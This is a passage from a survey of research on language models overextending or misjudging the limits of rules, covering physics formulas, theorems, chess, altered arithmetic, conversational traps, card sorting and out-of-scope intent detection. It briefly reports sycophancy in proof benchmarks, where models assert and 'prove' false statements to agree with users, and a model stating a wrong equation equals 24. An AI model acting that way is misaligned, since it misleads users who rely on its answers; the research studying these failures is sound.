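In another experiment, three models first judged whether the standard formula applied and then solved the problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected the formula in advance for only 13% of problems outside its range, so its judgement depended on when it was asked. Qwen3.5-9B rejected it for 18% and Qwen3-8B for 2%. Reminding the models of their judgements changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. The reminder also had no clear effect on problems they had judged to be outside the formula's range, though the interval for Qwen3.5-9B is too wide to rule out a substantial effect.

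Asking the models to recall the relevant formulas before solving each problem raised accuracy outside the formulas' range of validity by 11 points for Qwen3.5-9B but by only about 1 point for Qwen3-8B. All of these experiments ran without thinking mode, so they do not show whether a model that reasons at length before answering would make better use of its own judgement.

### What reinforcement learning repaired

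Ran and colleagues then tried to correct the error by training models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight programs for each problem and received a reward for each program that gave the correct answer. Training on 190 ordinary textbook problems raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 24 points on new atmospheric problems and by 19 points on problems from fields such as hydrology and ecology. Training with random rewards produced no such gain.

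The main training study trained models on some of the mechanisms and tested them on the rest. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 35% to 55% on the 46 traps, about level with the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash without thinking mode. The comparison somewhat favours Qwen3.5-9B, because only it had been trained on mechanisms of this kind. Qwen3-8B rose from 2% to 17%, but its outside accuracy on mechanisms it had not been trained on rose by only 2 to 9 points.

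Whether a mechanism was repaired depended mainly on whether the model could already solve it occasionally. If all eight programs fail, they all earn the same reward, and training has no reason to favour one over another. With a success rate of p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong programs is:

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

At p = 0.5% this chance is about 4%, and at p = 10% it is 57%. Qwen3-8B's results follow the same order:

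| Attempts correct before training | Groups with both right and wrong programs | Mechanisms learned |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | Under 4% | 6 of 32 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 4% to 15% | 10 of 14 |
| 2% to 10% | 15% to 57% | 7 of 9 |
| Over 10% | Over 57% | 10 of 10 |

On 14 mechanisms, Qwen3-8B never produced a correct answer in 1,280 attempts, and 13 of them stayed unsolved in every training run that started directly from the original model. The researchers gave one model 200 more training steps on eight mechanisms it had failed to learn, and it learned none of them.

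The logarithmic rule for carbon dioxide was among those 14. Qwen3.5-9B and a third model, Ministral 3 8B, also never used it successfully before training, but Qwen3.5-9B learned it through reinforcement learning. A model that fails 1,280 times may still succeed once in the far larger number of attempts it makes during training, so "never solved" does not mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

### Supplying the missing formula during training

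For 17 mechanisms that reinforcement learning had failed to repair, the researchers first trained Qwen3-8B on up to four worked examples each. To make the examples, they gave the model the correct formula, kept the programs that worked, and paired those programs with a version of the problem that omitted the formula. They randomly assigned the number of examples per mechanism, which separates the effect of the examples from differences in difficulty.

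After the same reinforcement learning, accuracy outside the formulas' range of validity was 61 points higher with examples than without. The model learned 16 of 26 cases with examples and none of 8 without. Most of the improvement came during reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy from 3% to 55% when the model had been given a single example. The example apparently made correct programs common enough for rewards to strengthen them. A smaller replication with Ministral 3 8B found a difference in the same direction but did not meet its pre-registered criterion, with an interval from −20 to 94 points.

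Training on a sentence containing the formula had no clear effect. The estimated gain was 6.5 points, with an interval from −9 to 20. When asked for the formula afterwards, the models never reproduced the sentence, so they may not have learned it.

The student also improved when it was trained to match, word by word, the predictions of a teacher that had the correct formula in its prompt. The teacher was a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B, and the student did not see the formula. On seven mechanisms that the student had never solved, accuracy outside the range of validity rose from 0% to 71%. It stayed at 0% when the teacher had no formula or the formula for a different mechanism, so the teaching procedure alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

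### Better answers and worse judgements

Rewarding correct answers did not teach the models to say where a formula applies. On the mechanisms they learned, their accuracy rose on problems both inside and outside the formula's range. But the rate at which they rejected the formula outside its range, minus the rate inside it, fell by about 10 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 15 for Qwen3.5-9B. Before training, Qwen3-8B solved only 37% of the problems inside the range on those mechanisms, so part of what it learned was how to do the calculation.

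Some of the decline may have an innocent explanation. A model that now uses the more general formula for every problem no longer needs to distinguish the two cases, and it might start to treat that formula as the standard one. Either way, the training did not reward it for judging well.

When the researchers added a separate reward for correct judgements, the models became much better at making them, including on mechanisms they had not practised. Compared with the answer reward alone, the difference in rejection rates was 25 points higher for Qwen3-8B and 55 points higher for Qwen3.5-9B. The main comparison did not meet all its pre-registered conditions, because accuracy in the two kinds of run differed by more than the three points allowed.

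The remaining errors were also more often old-rule answers. On practised mechanisms, old-rule answers rose from 30% to 75% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers outside the rule's range after answer-reward training. Much of this increase could come from other errors disappearing. On mechanisms the models had not practised, the share still rose by 20 points, while training with random rewards did not raise it.

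The training results also depend on practice problems that used the same templates as the test problems, with different numbers. For example, air rises less readily when it carries condensed water, and every model that practised the template for this effect solved it perfectly. But only 1 of 22 trained models solved a textbook thunderstorm problem that requires the same correction. One problem is not enough to measure how well the training transfers, and nobody has repeated the experiments on larger models.

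### Theorems with a missing hypothesis

The same error occurs in mathematics, where the limits of a rule are usually exact. A theorem guarantees its conclusion only if all its hypotheses hold. For example, if a sequence of continuous functions converges uniformly, its limit is also continuous. "Uniformly" means that the largest distance between the functions and their limit shrinks to zero. The statement is false without "uniformly". The functions x, x², x³, ... are continuous from 0 to 1. At any x below 1, such as 0.9, their values shrink toward zero, but at x = 1 they are always 1, so the limit has a jump.

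Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) built the test in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* by removing one hypothesis at a time from 6,748 undergraduate theorems. They kept 4,707 statements for which they could write a program to check whether a proposed counterexample satisfies every remaining hypothesis and violates the conclusion. On 201 test problems, six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families found a valid counterexample for 42% to 58%. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found one for 30%.

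Training on counterexamples alone made the small model reject too many true theorems. When asked whether each of 347 true theorems was true or false, it called 70% of them false, up from 2.6% before training, though the untrained model had often run out of space before reaching a verdict. Its success rate at finding counterexamples barely improved, reaching 35%. In one case it offered the sequence x, x², x³ as a counterexample to the true version of the convergence theorem, even though the sequence violates the theorem's hypothesis.

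Reinforcement learning raised the model's success at finding counterexamples to 50%. Its effect on how often the model recognized true theorems depended on the reward. One scheme gave partial credit for examples that satisfied some hypotheses and penalized the model for replying that no counterexample existed. A second scheme gave zero for both a wrong example and that reply. Given the true theorems in the training format, the model recognized 34% after the first scheme and 65% after the second, compared with none after training on counterexamples alone. Every statement in the training data was false, so the partial credit had taught the model that attempting a counterexample was always better than accepting a statement.

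A more direct test of overextension is whether a model checks a theorem's conditions before using it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gave models a statement to prove and a lemma, a smaller result that might help. In 839 problems, they changed the statement just enough to break one of the lemma's conditions. In one example, the lemma applies to distance measures that stay the same under multiplication from either side, but the statement guarantees this only for the left side. A model not trained for this task overlooked the difference and accepted the lemma.

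Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly rejected the lemma in 72% of these problems. After training on ordinary examples of useful and useless lemmas, it rejected only 19%, although its accuracy on ordinary statements from one collection rose from 64% to 93%. Adding altered statements to the training raised the rejection rate to 88%. The model also scored 88% on the ordinary statements, so it was not rejecting lemmas indiscriminately. Its score for solving whole problems rose only slightly, from 33.7% to 35.1%, on the MATH-Perturb problems that require a new method.

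### Requests to prove false statements

Researchers also alter a theorem to make it false and ask a model to prove it. The best models of 2025 could already reject such statements at an elementary level. In a pilot with five false statements, *FormInv* (2026) found that the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 accepted none. Several other models accepted the false claim that two sets A and B must be equal if their overlap is A. B may contain additional elements, as when A is {1} and B is {1, 2}.

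Research mathematics is much harder. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements made from the abstracts of recent papers, for example by reversing an implication. A model succeeds if it says that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 72%, GPT-5.4 on 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 58% of a separate set of research questions correctly, so poor mathematical ability alone does not explain the low scores. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 suggests that such scores go out of date quickly.

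A request for a proof implies that the statement is true, so a model may fail because it goes along with the user rather than because it misapplies a theorem. *BrokenMath* (2025), which alters competition problems in the same way, treats the error as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. The two causes can't be distinguished from the final score, but sometimes they can be from the proofs. Graders' notes in *QEDBENCH* (2026) describe an answer by o3-deep-research that contained everything needed to disprove a statement but still asserted that it was correct. GPT-5 Pro recognized that a different statement was false, but then offered a proof of another false statement instead.

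Errors are especially hard to detect when a proof uses a real theorem in the wrong setting. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight failed proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each contained at least one unjustified claim that the argument depended on. Their detection tool searched for phrases such as "well-known" or "standard argument" and then asked a language model to judge the claim. It caught four of the proofs. In the four it missed, Gemini had applied, without comment, a valid theorem or formula where its conditions did not hold. One proof, for example, used a known integral formula as though an extra factor in the problem made no difference, when that factor was the point of the question. Eight proofs from one model are too few to establish how common the error is, but they show why a search for suspicious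 wording would miss it.

### Hypotheses that authors leave unstated

Mathematicians often omit conditions that they expect readers to supply. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) lists examples from one of the field's leading journals. One theorem leaves out the standard technical condition that its sets are measurable, which its author intended. Another needs the condition that a quantity T is greater than 1, because an inequality in it may fail when T equals 1.

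When a conjecture omits a hypothesis that specialists take for granted, it is harder to say what counts as overextension. A model that proves the intended theorem has read the conjecture as a specialist would, while one that rejects it using a case the hypothesis would exclude is literally correct but may be unhelpful. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports this second behaviour in tests on randomly chosen conjectures. One model offered a graph with a single point as a "literal counterexample". Others labelled their refutations as applying only to the conjecture as stated and listed amendments that would rule out the counterexample, which covers both readings. Researchers who delete a hypothesis must also check that an expert would not assume it anyway.

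## Rules taught by the experimenter

An experimenter who teaches a model a new rule knows which cases and exceptions the model has seen. Outsiders rarely know this about a commercial model and a textbook formula, so a model that handles an exception correctly may have worked it out or may have seen it many times in training.

Researchers can teach a rule through training, which changes the model, or in the prompt, which does not.

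### How many exceptions a rule can survive

Some rules fail at scattered exceptions. English verbs form the past tense with *-ed*, but *go* and *sing* do not. In 2016, the linguist Charles Yang proposed the Tolerance Principle, which predicts how many exceptions a learner can meet and still adopt the rule:

largest number of exceptions = N / ln N

N is the number of different items the learner has met that the rule could apply to. For 100 verbs, N / ln N is 21.7, so the rule tolerates at most 21 exceptions. The tolerated share of exceptions falls as N grows, to 14% of 1,000 items and 11% of 10,000.

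The formula comes from a model of how long it takes to produce a word. In simplified form, a learner with a rule first checks a list of exceptions and applies the rule only if the word is not there. With e exceptions, every regular word takes e checks. A learner without a rule has to search a list of all N words, ordered from most to least common. If the frequency of the word in position r is proportional to 1/r, which is roughly true of ordinary language, that search takes about N / ln N checks on average. The rule saves time only if e is smaller than this average.

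The principle predicts that learning is all or nothing, and that only the number of different items matters, not how often each is repeated. Experiments with infants fit the first prediction. For 16 sentences the threshold is 5.77 exceptions, and 14-month-olds learned a word-order rule from 11 examples and 5 exceptions but not from 10 and 6.

In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) ran a similar test on BabyBERTa, a small model designed to learn from about as much language as a young child hears. They trained many copies from scratch on sentences of three made-up words followed by the same words in a new order. The rule swapped the first two words (A B C, B A C), and the exceptions swapped the last two (A B C, A C B). They then tested with new words whether the model gave the rule's order a higher probability than an order it had never seen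 (A B C, C A B).

Accuracy declined gradually as the share of exceptions rose. None of six statistical tests found a significant jump at the predicted threshold, and accuracy was often high well beyond it. Repetition also mattered, since ten passes through 4,000 sentences worked about as well as four passes through 10,000.

The high accuracy beyond the threshold is weak evidence against the principle, because the test never compared the rule with its exceptions. A model that had learned both orders as separate patterns would have passed. A second experiment made that comparison, using strings of 16 binary digits that usually began with 1, and also found no jump. But the exceptions in both experiments were random, so a model could not predict which new items would be exceptions. The experiments therefore test only whether a model keeps a rule despite exceptions.

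### A formal definition of overgeneralization

Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, defines overgeneralization for a model trained on known exceptions. The experimenter starts with a set of training questions, A, whose answers all follow a rule, and replaces the answers to a random part of it, C, with wrong ones. After training, the experimenter scores the model against the rule's original answers. The model overgeneralizes if:

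accuracy on C ≥ accuracy on the rest of A

A graded version allows accuracy on C to be lower by up to a chosen amount, ε.

Suppose the training set has 100 short stories such as "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk", each with a question such as whether Alice is in the park. The experimenter reverses 20 of the training answers, then scores the model's answers by the original rule. A model that applies the rule to every story with 90% success gets 18 of those 20 and 72 of the other 80 right. It overgeneralizes, because its accuracy is the same on both parts. A model that has memorized every training answer gets none of the 20 and all of the 80 right.

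Ignoring exceptions is desirable when they are errors in the data, but it is overextension when they are real, like *went*. The definition of overgeneralizing also includes a model that guesses at random, since its accuracy is the same on both parts, so researchers must report overall accuracy too.

Duneau used such stories to compare simulated quantum circuits with small neural networks. The quantum model overgeneralized when up to 30% of the answers were altered, and began to memorize the alterations substantially only at 40%. The neural network showed no clear trend. Its accuracy fell on new stories by about the same amount whether all the training answers were correct or half were altered, which suggests it was memorizing in both cases.

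### Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

Training can also teach a rule that no user would want. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern. One pattern for countries was "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The wording was deliberately neutral, so that it gave no hint of the subject. The researchers then tested the same facts in a pattern from another area, such as one used for artistic genres:

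| Model size (parameters) | Pattern from training | Reworded sentence | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 84% | 40% |

The reworded sentences serve as surface variants. New wording alone lowered the largest model's score by 10 points, while another area's pattern lowered it by 54, so the model had associated the pattern with the subject. For the smallest model, any unfamiliar wording lowered the score nearly as much as another area's pattern did, so the same conclusion is much weaker.

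The largest model also scored 93% when the researchers kept the trained pattern but replaced key words with their opposites. It gave the trained answer even when that answer no longer fit the sentence. Random words in the same pattern usually did not produce the trained answer, with a score of 13%.

Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in commercial models. When GPT-4o judged whether short messages were positive or negative, its score fell from 69% with familiar patterns to 36% with others. But the researchers did not know which patterns GPT-4o had seen in training, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. Part of the drop therefore follows from how they sorted the patterns. The OLMo-2 experiment avoids this problem because they chose the patterns themselves. They call the GPT-4o results speculative and did not test reasoning models.

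### Chess positions that never occurred in training

In chess, the rules for moving pieces stay the same in many positions where good strategy changes. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions, each paired with the best move according to the chess program Stockfish. They first removed every position with extra pieces, such as three white queens. The training data contained only positions and moves, with no statement of the rules.

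The model's moves were always legal in familiar kinds of positions, legal about 97% of the time in positions with extra pieces, and legal 90% of the time on extreme boards with up to 15 white knights. The movement rules still hold on all these boards, so the results show that the model can apply a rule to unfamiliar cases, but not whether it recognizes a rule's limits.

Pins come closer to testing the limit of a rule. A pinned piece may not make a move it could normally make if that would expose its own king to attack. The model broke this rule in only 4 of 342 puzzles with a pinned piece. But it could often move another piece instead, so it did not have to recognize every pin.

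The researchers also had the model play two chess variants. Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Horde gives White 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of them.

| Game | Legal moves | Place in a tournament with five weakened engines | Rating on the website Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | 6th | 1178 |

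The model followed the rules in both variants but adapted its strategy less well. On Lichess, its Chess960 rating matched its standard chess rating, possibly because human opponents also rely on memorized openings, while Stockfish calculates its moves from scratch. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the conference version of the study, also describes the model's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited. The poor results in Horde are weak evidence of overextension because the input did not indicate that the goal had changed.

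### Altered arithmetic inferred from examples

An experimenter can teach a model a new rule in the prompt, without training it. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed arithmetic in nine ways, such as adding a constant to every result, making every result negative or swapping two digits wherever they occur. The models were told in the instructions that they were in a world where mathematical notation had changed, but they had to infer the specific change from solved examples.

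A single example is rarely enough. If 4 + 3 = 12, the plus sign might mean multiplication, or every sum might be 5 too high. A second example, 10 + 2 = 17, rules out multiplication. O'Brien and colleagues concede that several rules may fit even a long list of examples. In one condition, they also stated the rule:

| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples | 512 examples and the stated rule |
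|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% | 39.7% |

Without examples, the models scored about 20% because the altered rule happens to give the usual answer on about a fifth of the problems. With 512 examples, stating the rule added 9 points for GPT-5 and 31 for Qwen2.5 72B, so most of Qwen's difficulty was in finding the rule. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano ran in thinking mode, which may explain some of their advantage.

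O'Brien and colleagues also sorted Qwen2.5 72B's errors. With more examples, the model gave the ordinary answer less often on most tasks, but it made more failed attempts at the new rule. Counting only ordinary answers would therefore exaggerate its progress. When the task was to swap or reverse digits, the model often reverted to ordinary arithmetic even after 512 examples.

One alteration, which rotates the digits of each number, produced something close to over-restriction. The rotation often changes nothing. For example, rotating 52 by two places gives 52 again. Qwen did worse when the prompt stated this rule. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model abandoned ordinary answers that were still correct because it treated a new rule as requiring a new answer.

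Practice did not teach the model to infer rules in general. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on eight alterations and tested it on a ninth. Accuracy rose by 31 points when the untrained alteration made results negative but fell by 26 points when it swapped digits. Similarly, training Qwen3-8B on physics problems had brought only small gains on mechanisms it had not practised.

### A long run of one strategy

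In everyday use, a model often adopts a strategy from earlier in the conversation. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model abandons that strategy when the problem changes. Most of its 1,050 conversations establish a strategy or rule, move on to unrelated topics, and end with a related question that needs a different approach.

In one conversation, the task is to make 24 from four numbers. The earlier problems need only basic arithmetic, such as (6 × 8) / (8 − 6). The final numbers are 0, 2, 2 and 8, which cannot make 24 with the four basic operations. The model solved this final problem when it was given without the earlier conversation, using a factorial (0! = 1) to get 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!). When the earlier conversation was included, the model answered (8 × (2 + 2)) − 0, which equals 32, and wrote that the result was 24.

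The usual version of this game does not allow factorials, so a solver could reasonably have replied that the task was impossible. The false equation is wrong whether or not factorials are allowed.

Other conversations change the task itself. The user first requires a strict technical format for a production system, then asks for a quick local check that needs only a plain number. These are the scores with and without the full conversation:

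| Final question | Gemini 3 Flash, without | Gemini 3 Flash, with | Qwen3-30B, without | Qwen3-30B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem, different strategy | 71% | 44% | 63% | 51% |
| New task | 87% | 47% | 86% | 77% |

The length of the conversation does not explain these losses. For a subset of the new-task questions, the researchers wrote similar conversations without a trap. The score was 92% with no conversation, 94% with the harmless one and 31% with the trap. A quarter of the trap conversation was enough to lower the score to 36%.

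The scores are a less clear measure of wrong answers because they average marks for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency, so an answer with the right number in an unwanted format loses points. Language models also assigned the marks, and they disagreed. On the same subset, GPT-5.2 gave the answers after the trap 45% for correctness, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 70%. Both gave at least 97% to answers produced without the conversation, so the direction of the effect is clear.

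An instruction describing the possible traps raised Gemini's overall score with the full conversation by 12 points, about half of the drop the conversation had caused. Qwen's score rose by 4 points.

### Rule changes without warning

In these tests, the model is never told whether its answer to the altered problem was right. Psychologists use tasks in which feedback is the only sign that a rule has changed. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from 1948, a person matches cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each match is right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes without warning.

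A *perseverative error* is an answer that follows the old rule after feedback has shown that it no longer works. *Trials to recovery* is the number of trials from the rule change to the end of a required run of correct answers. Suppose the rule changes from colour to shape, and recovery requires five correct answers in a row. A player matches by colour twice, then by number once, then by shape five times. The first error is unavoidable, the second is perseverative, and the third is a sensible guess. Recovery takes eight trials, and the minimum is six for a player who doesn't foresee the change.

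Early results with language models conflicted. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every tested model scored well below human accuracy. People make fewer perseverative errors with more exposure to the new rule, but the models did not. A month later, *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) stated the opposite conclusion in its title.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave the test to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each rule, they divided the five required correct answers by the number of trials used, so the example above scores 5/8, or 0.63. Eleven people averaged 0.84 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models could. The top models matched or exceeded the human range in text, but models in general did worse with pictures of the cards.

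When tested with pictures, weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule. Some went back to a rule that feedback had ruled out. Others drifted away from a rule that still worked, which is over-restriction. Card sorting is so well known that a model may recognize the test and expect the rule to change, so success is weaker evidence about how it handles unexpected changes.

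Feedback in reversal learning is unreliable. In the version described by *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), one option is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swap after 50 trials. A single failure of the better option is weak evidence of a swap, because that option fails 20% of the time anyway. Each failure is four times as likely if the options have swapped, though, so three in a row are 64 times as likely. Switching after every failure would be over-restriction, and ignoring a long series of failures would be perseveration. The paper reports 32 runs with Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Centaur shifted only weakly away from the option that had become worse, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

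A reversal can also test whether a model that sees part of a change infers the rest. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a task with four invented words. The correct response to each word is "left" or "right", and all four correct responses flip together. A model that has learned this should change its answers to the other three words after seeing that one has flipped.

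### Changing rules for agents

Similar tests now exist for agents, which are models that take actions and use tools. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents many tools for the same job and silently changed which ones were reliable. Ye compared each session with a matched one in which nothing changed, to separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns. Less capable models often left out the reliable tools, while frontier models kept using them alongside the others.

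In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), an agent must work out which objects activate a device. At first the device requires two objects together, but after several successes a different object activates it. The agent must then give up both the rule it learned and the assumption that there is one stable rule.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such changes hurt performance. An agent repeatedly chose among four actions whose value depended on a hidden rule, and could run trials to investigate. Midway, one factor replaced another in the rule, and the effect of a third reversed. On a scale where random choices score 0% and perfect choices score 100%, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67% and GPT-6 Sol 62%. They scored 64% and 48%, respectively, for identifying what had changed.

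Without the change, the eight models scored only 6 points higher on average, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 15. GPT-6 Sol's score barely moved, so most of its shortfall came from not fully working out the rule.

The first answer after a change is a poor measure of adaptation. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) found that agents scored about 36 points lower on the first task affected by a change than on the last task before it. If nothing signals the change, part of that loss is unavoidable, so the paper also tracks how much of the loss remains several tasks later.

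### From small models to large ones

The amount of data a small model needs does not predict how much a large one needs. BabyBERTa started untrained and needed thousands of sentences to learn a simple change of word order. GPT-5, already trained on a vast amount of text, solved 73% of altered sums after eight examples. BabyBERTa's gradual response to exceptions is therefore weak evidence about how a large model would treat exceptions listed in a prompt.

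Artificial rules also differ from natural ones in that their limits have no physical cause. The formula for heating water fails at 100 °C for a physical reason, which a model can know even if it has never seen that particular problem. There is no comparable reason for an experimenter to swap two digits or alter 20 random answers. A large model might therefore recognize natural limits more easily than artificial ones. But it has also had far more practice with a textbook formula than with a rule from the prompt, which could make the formula harder to abandon. The error rates in these experiments are poor estimates of how often a commercial model overextends a real formula.

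Their causal findings are more likely to carry over, especially when the same experiment gives the same result at several sizes. The penalty for using another area's sentence pattern was 51 points for the smallest OLMo-2 model and 54 for one with 13 times as many parameters, so size alone does not seem to remove it. Larger models did infer altered arithmetic better, with scores rising from 17% for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 51% for the 72B version with 512 examples.

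## Cases where no available rule applies

When the simple heating formula no longer applies, another formula gives the answer, but some cases have no replacement rule. Suppose a bank's automated assistant can show balances, transfer money and block lost or stolen cards. None of these actions helps a customer who wants to dispute a card payment. Blocking the card because the request mentions one would overextend the rule for lost or stolen cards. The assistant should take none of the three actions and say that it can't help.

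Agents face the same situation when none of their tools can do a job, as does any model when a question omits a fact that every method of answering needs. As with validity judgements, tests of whether a model recognizes these situations must also include cases where an option does apply.

### Requests outside a system's scope

Designers of task-oriented assistants call the purpose of a request its *intent*, and a request is *out of scope* if it matches none of the intents the assistant handles. An ordinary classifier assigns every request to one of the intents it has learned, so a test that contains only those intents cannot show how it handles out-of-scope requests. Larson and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with CLINC150, now a standard data set. It contains 22,500 requests covering 150 intents from several domains, along with requests that match none of those intents.

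Most detectors score how unusual a request looks, compare the score with a threshold, and then either reject the request or pass it to the classifier.

Some scores measure the classifier's uncertainty. The simplest is one minus the highest probability that the classifier gives to any intent. If it gives three intents 40%, 35% and 25%, the score is 0.60. The weakness of this score comes from the formula that produces the probabilities, known as softmax:

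probability of intent i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is a raw number for how well the request matches intent i. Only the differences between these numbers affect the probabilities. Raw numbers of 8, 4 and 4 give the first intent a probability of 96%, and so do −2, −6 and −6, although the second set indicates a poor match with every intent. Another approach is to train several copies of the classifier and measure how much they disagree.

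Other scores measure the distance from a new request to the nearest group of known ones, often divided by that group's usual spread. A model first converts each request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that acts as a position in space, so that requests with similar meanings lie close together. A request far from every group gets a high score even if one group is slightly closer than the rest.

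### One threshold and two kinds of error

These invented scores for the bank's assistant show how a threshold works:

| Request | In scope? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "What's my balance?" | Yes | 0.2 |
| "Send 50 euros to Anna" | Yes | 0.4 |
| "I've lost my card" | Yes | 0.5 |
| "Raise the limit on my card" | No | 0.6 |
| "Stop my card from working" | Yes | 0.7 |
| "Dispute a card payment" | No | 0.9 |
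| "Someone took my purse" | Yes | 1.1 |
| "What's a good savings rate?" | No | 1.2 |
| "Book a table for two" | No | 1.5 |
| "Who won the match?" | No | 2.0 |

No threshold separates the two groups. The designer can only choose which errors the assistant makes:

| Reject if the score is above | Out-of-scope requests rejected | In-scope requests wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 60% | 0% |
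| 0.80 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 40% |

The middle column is the hit rate, which researchers in this field usually call *recall*, and the last column is the false-alarm rate, or *false-positive rate*.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a random out-of-scope request scores higher than a random in-scope one. In the example, this holds for 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

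The *false-positive rate at 95% recall* describes performance at one demanding threshold instead. The researcher lowers the threshold until the detector rejects at least 95% of the out-of-scope requests, then reports the share of in-scope requests it also rejects. With only five out-of-scope requests, the detector has to reject all of them, which gives a rate of 40%. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore still reject two in five in-scope requests. Some papers instead fix the share of in-scope requests accepted and report the share of out-of-scope requests that are also accepted, so readers need to check which version a paper uses.

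The best threshold also depends on how common out-of-scope requests are. Suppose they make up 50 of every 1,000. At the rates in the table, a threshold of 0.55 would reject all 50 but also 380 valid requests, so only 12% of the rejections would be correct. A threshold of 1.15 would accept 20 of the 50 but reject no valid requests.

### Why near cases are harder than remote ones

The two out-of-scope requests with the lowest scores are both about cards. They share a topic and vocabulary with a known intent, so their embeddings lie near it, while a question about a football match is far from everything the assistant handles. The known examples also don't settle where an intent ends, much as the pupil's numbers up to 1000 didn't settle how "+2" applies beyond them. For example, messages about lost cards don't show whether the intent also covers card limits.

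Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, try to draw this limit more tightly. People express the same intent in different ways, so a single region around all the examples of an intent may include a lot of empty space. The researchers divide each intent into two groups of similar requests and give each group its own radius:

radius = average distance from the centre + λ × standard deviation of the distances

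score = smallest value of (distance to a group's centre / that group's radius)

The detector rejects a request if its score is above 1, which means the request lies outside every group. Suppose the examples in a group are 4 units from its centre on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The radius is 4.5 with λ = 0.5 and 5 with λ = 1. A new request 4.8 units from the centre is out of scope with the smaller radius (4.8/4.5 = 1.07) and in scope with the larger one (4.8/5 = 0.96).

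λ effectively sets the threshold, even though the nominal cutoff is 1. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 31% of a group's own examples lie outside its radius when λ is 0.5, and 16% when λ is 1. Some of these would still fall inside another group. The researchers used 0.5 for CLINC150 and 1 for two other data sets, one on banking and one on programming questions.

They compared their method with seven earlier ones using the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of rejections that are right:

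F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Xu, Kang and Lü's method had the highest F1 for out-of-scope requests in every setting, by margins of 0.85% to 17.12%. They varied the difficulty by changing the share of a data set's intents that they treated as known. F1 fell for all the methods as this share grew, which they attribute to greater overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests.

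Part of that fall could come from the mix of requests, because treating more intents as known leaves fewer out-of-scope requests in the test. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has an F1 of 0.93 if three-quarters of the requests are out of scope, but 0.82 if one-quarter are. AUROC does not depend on this mix.

### Asking a language model about uncertain requests

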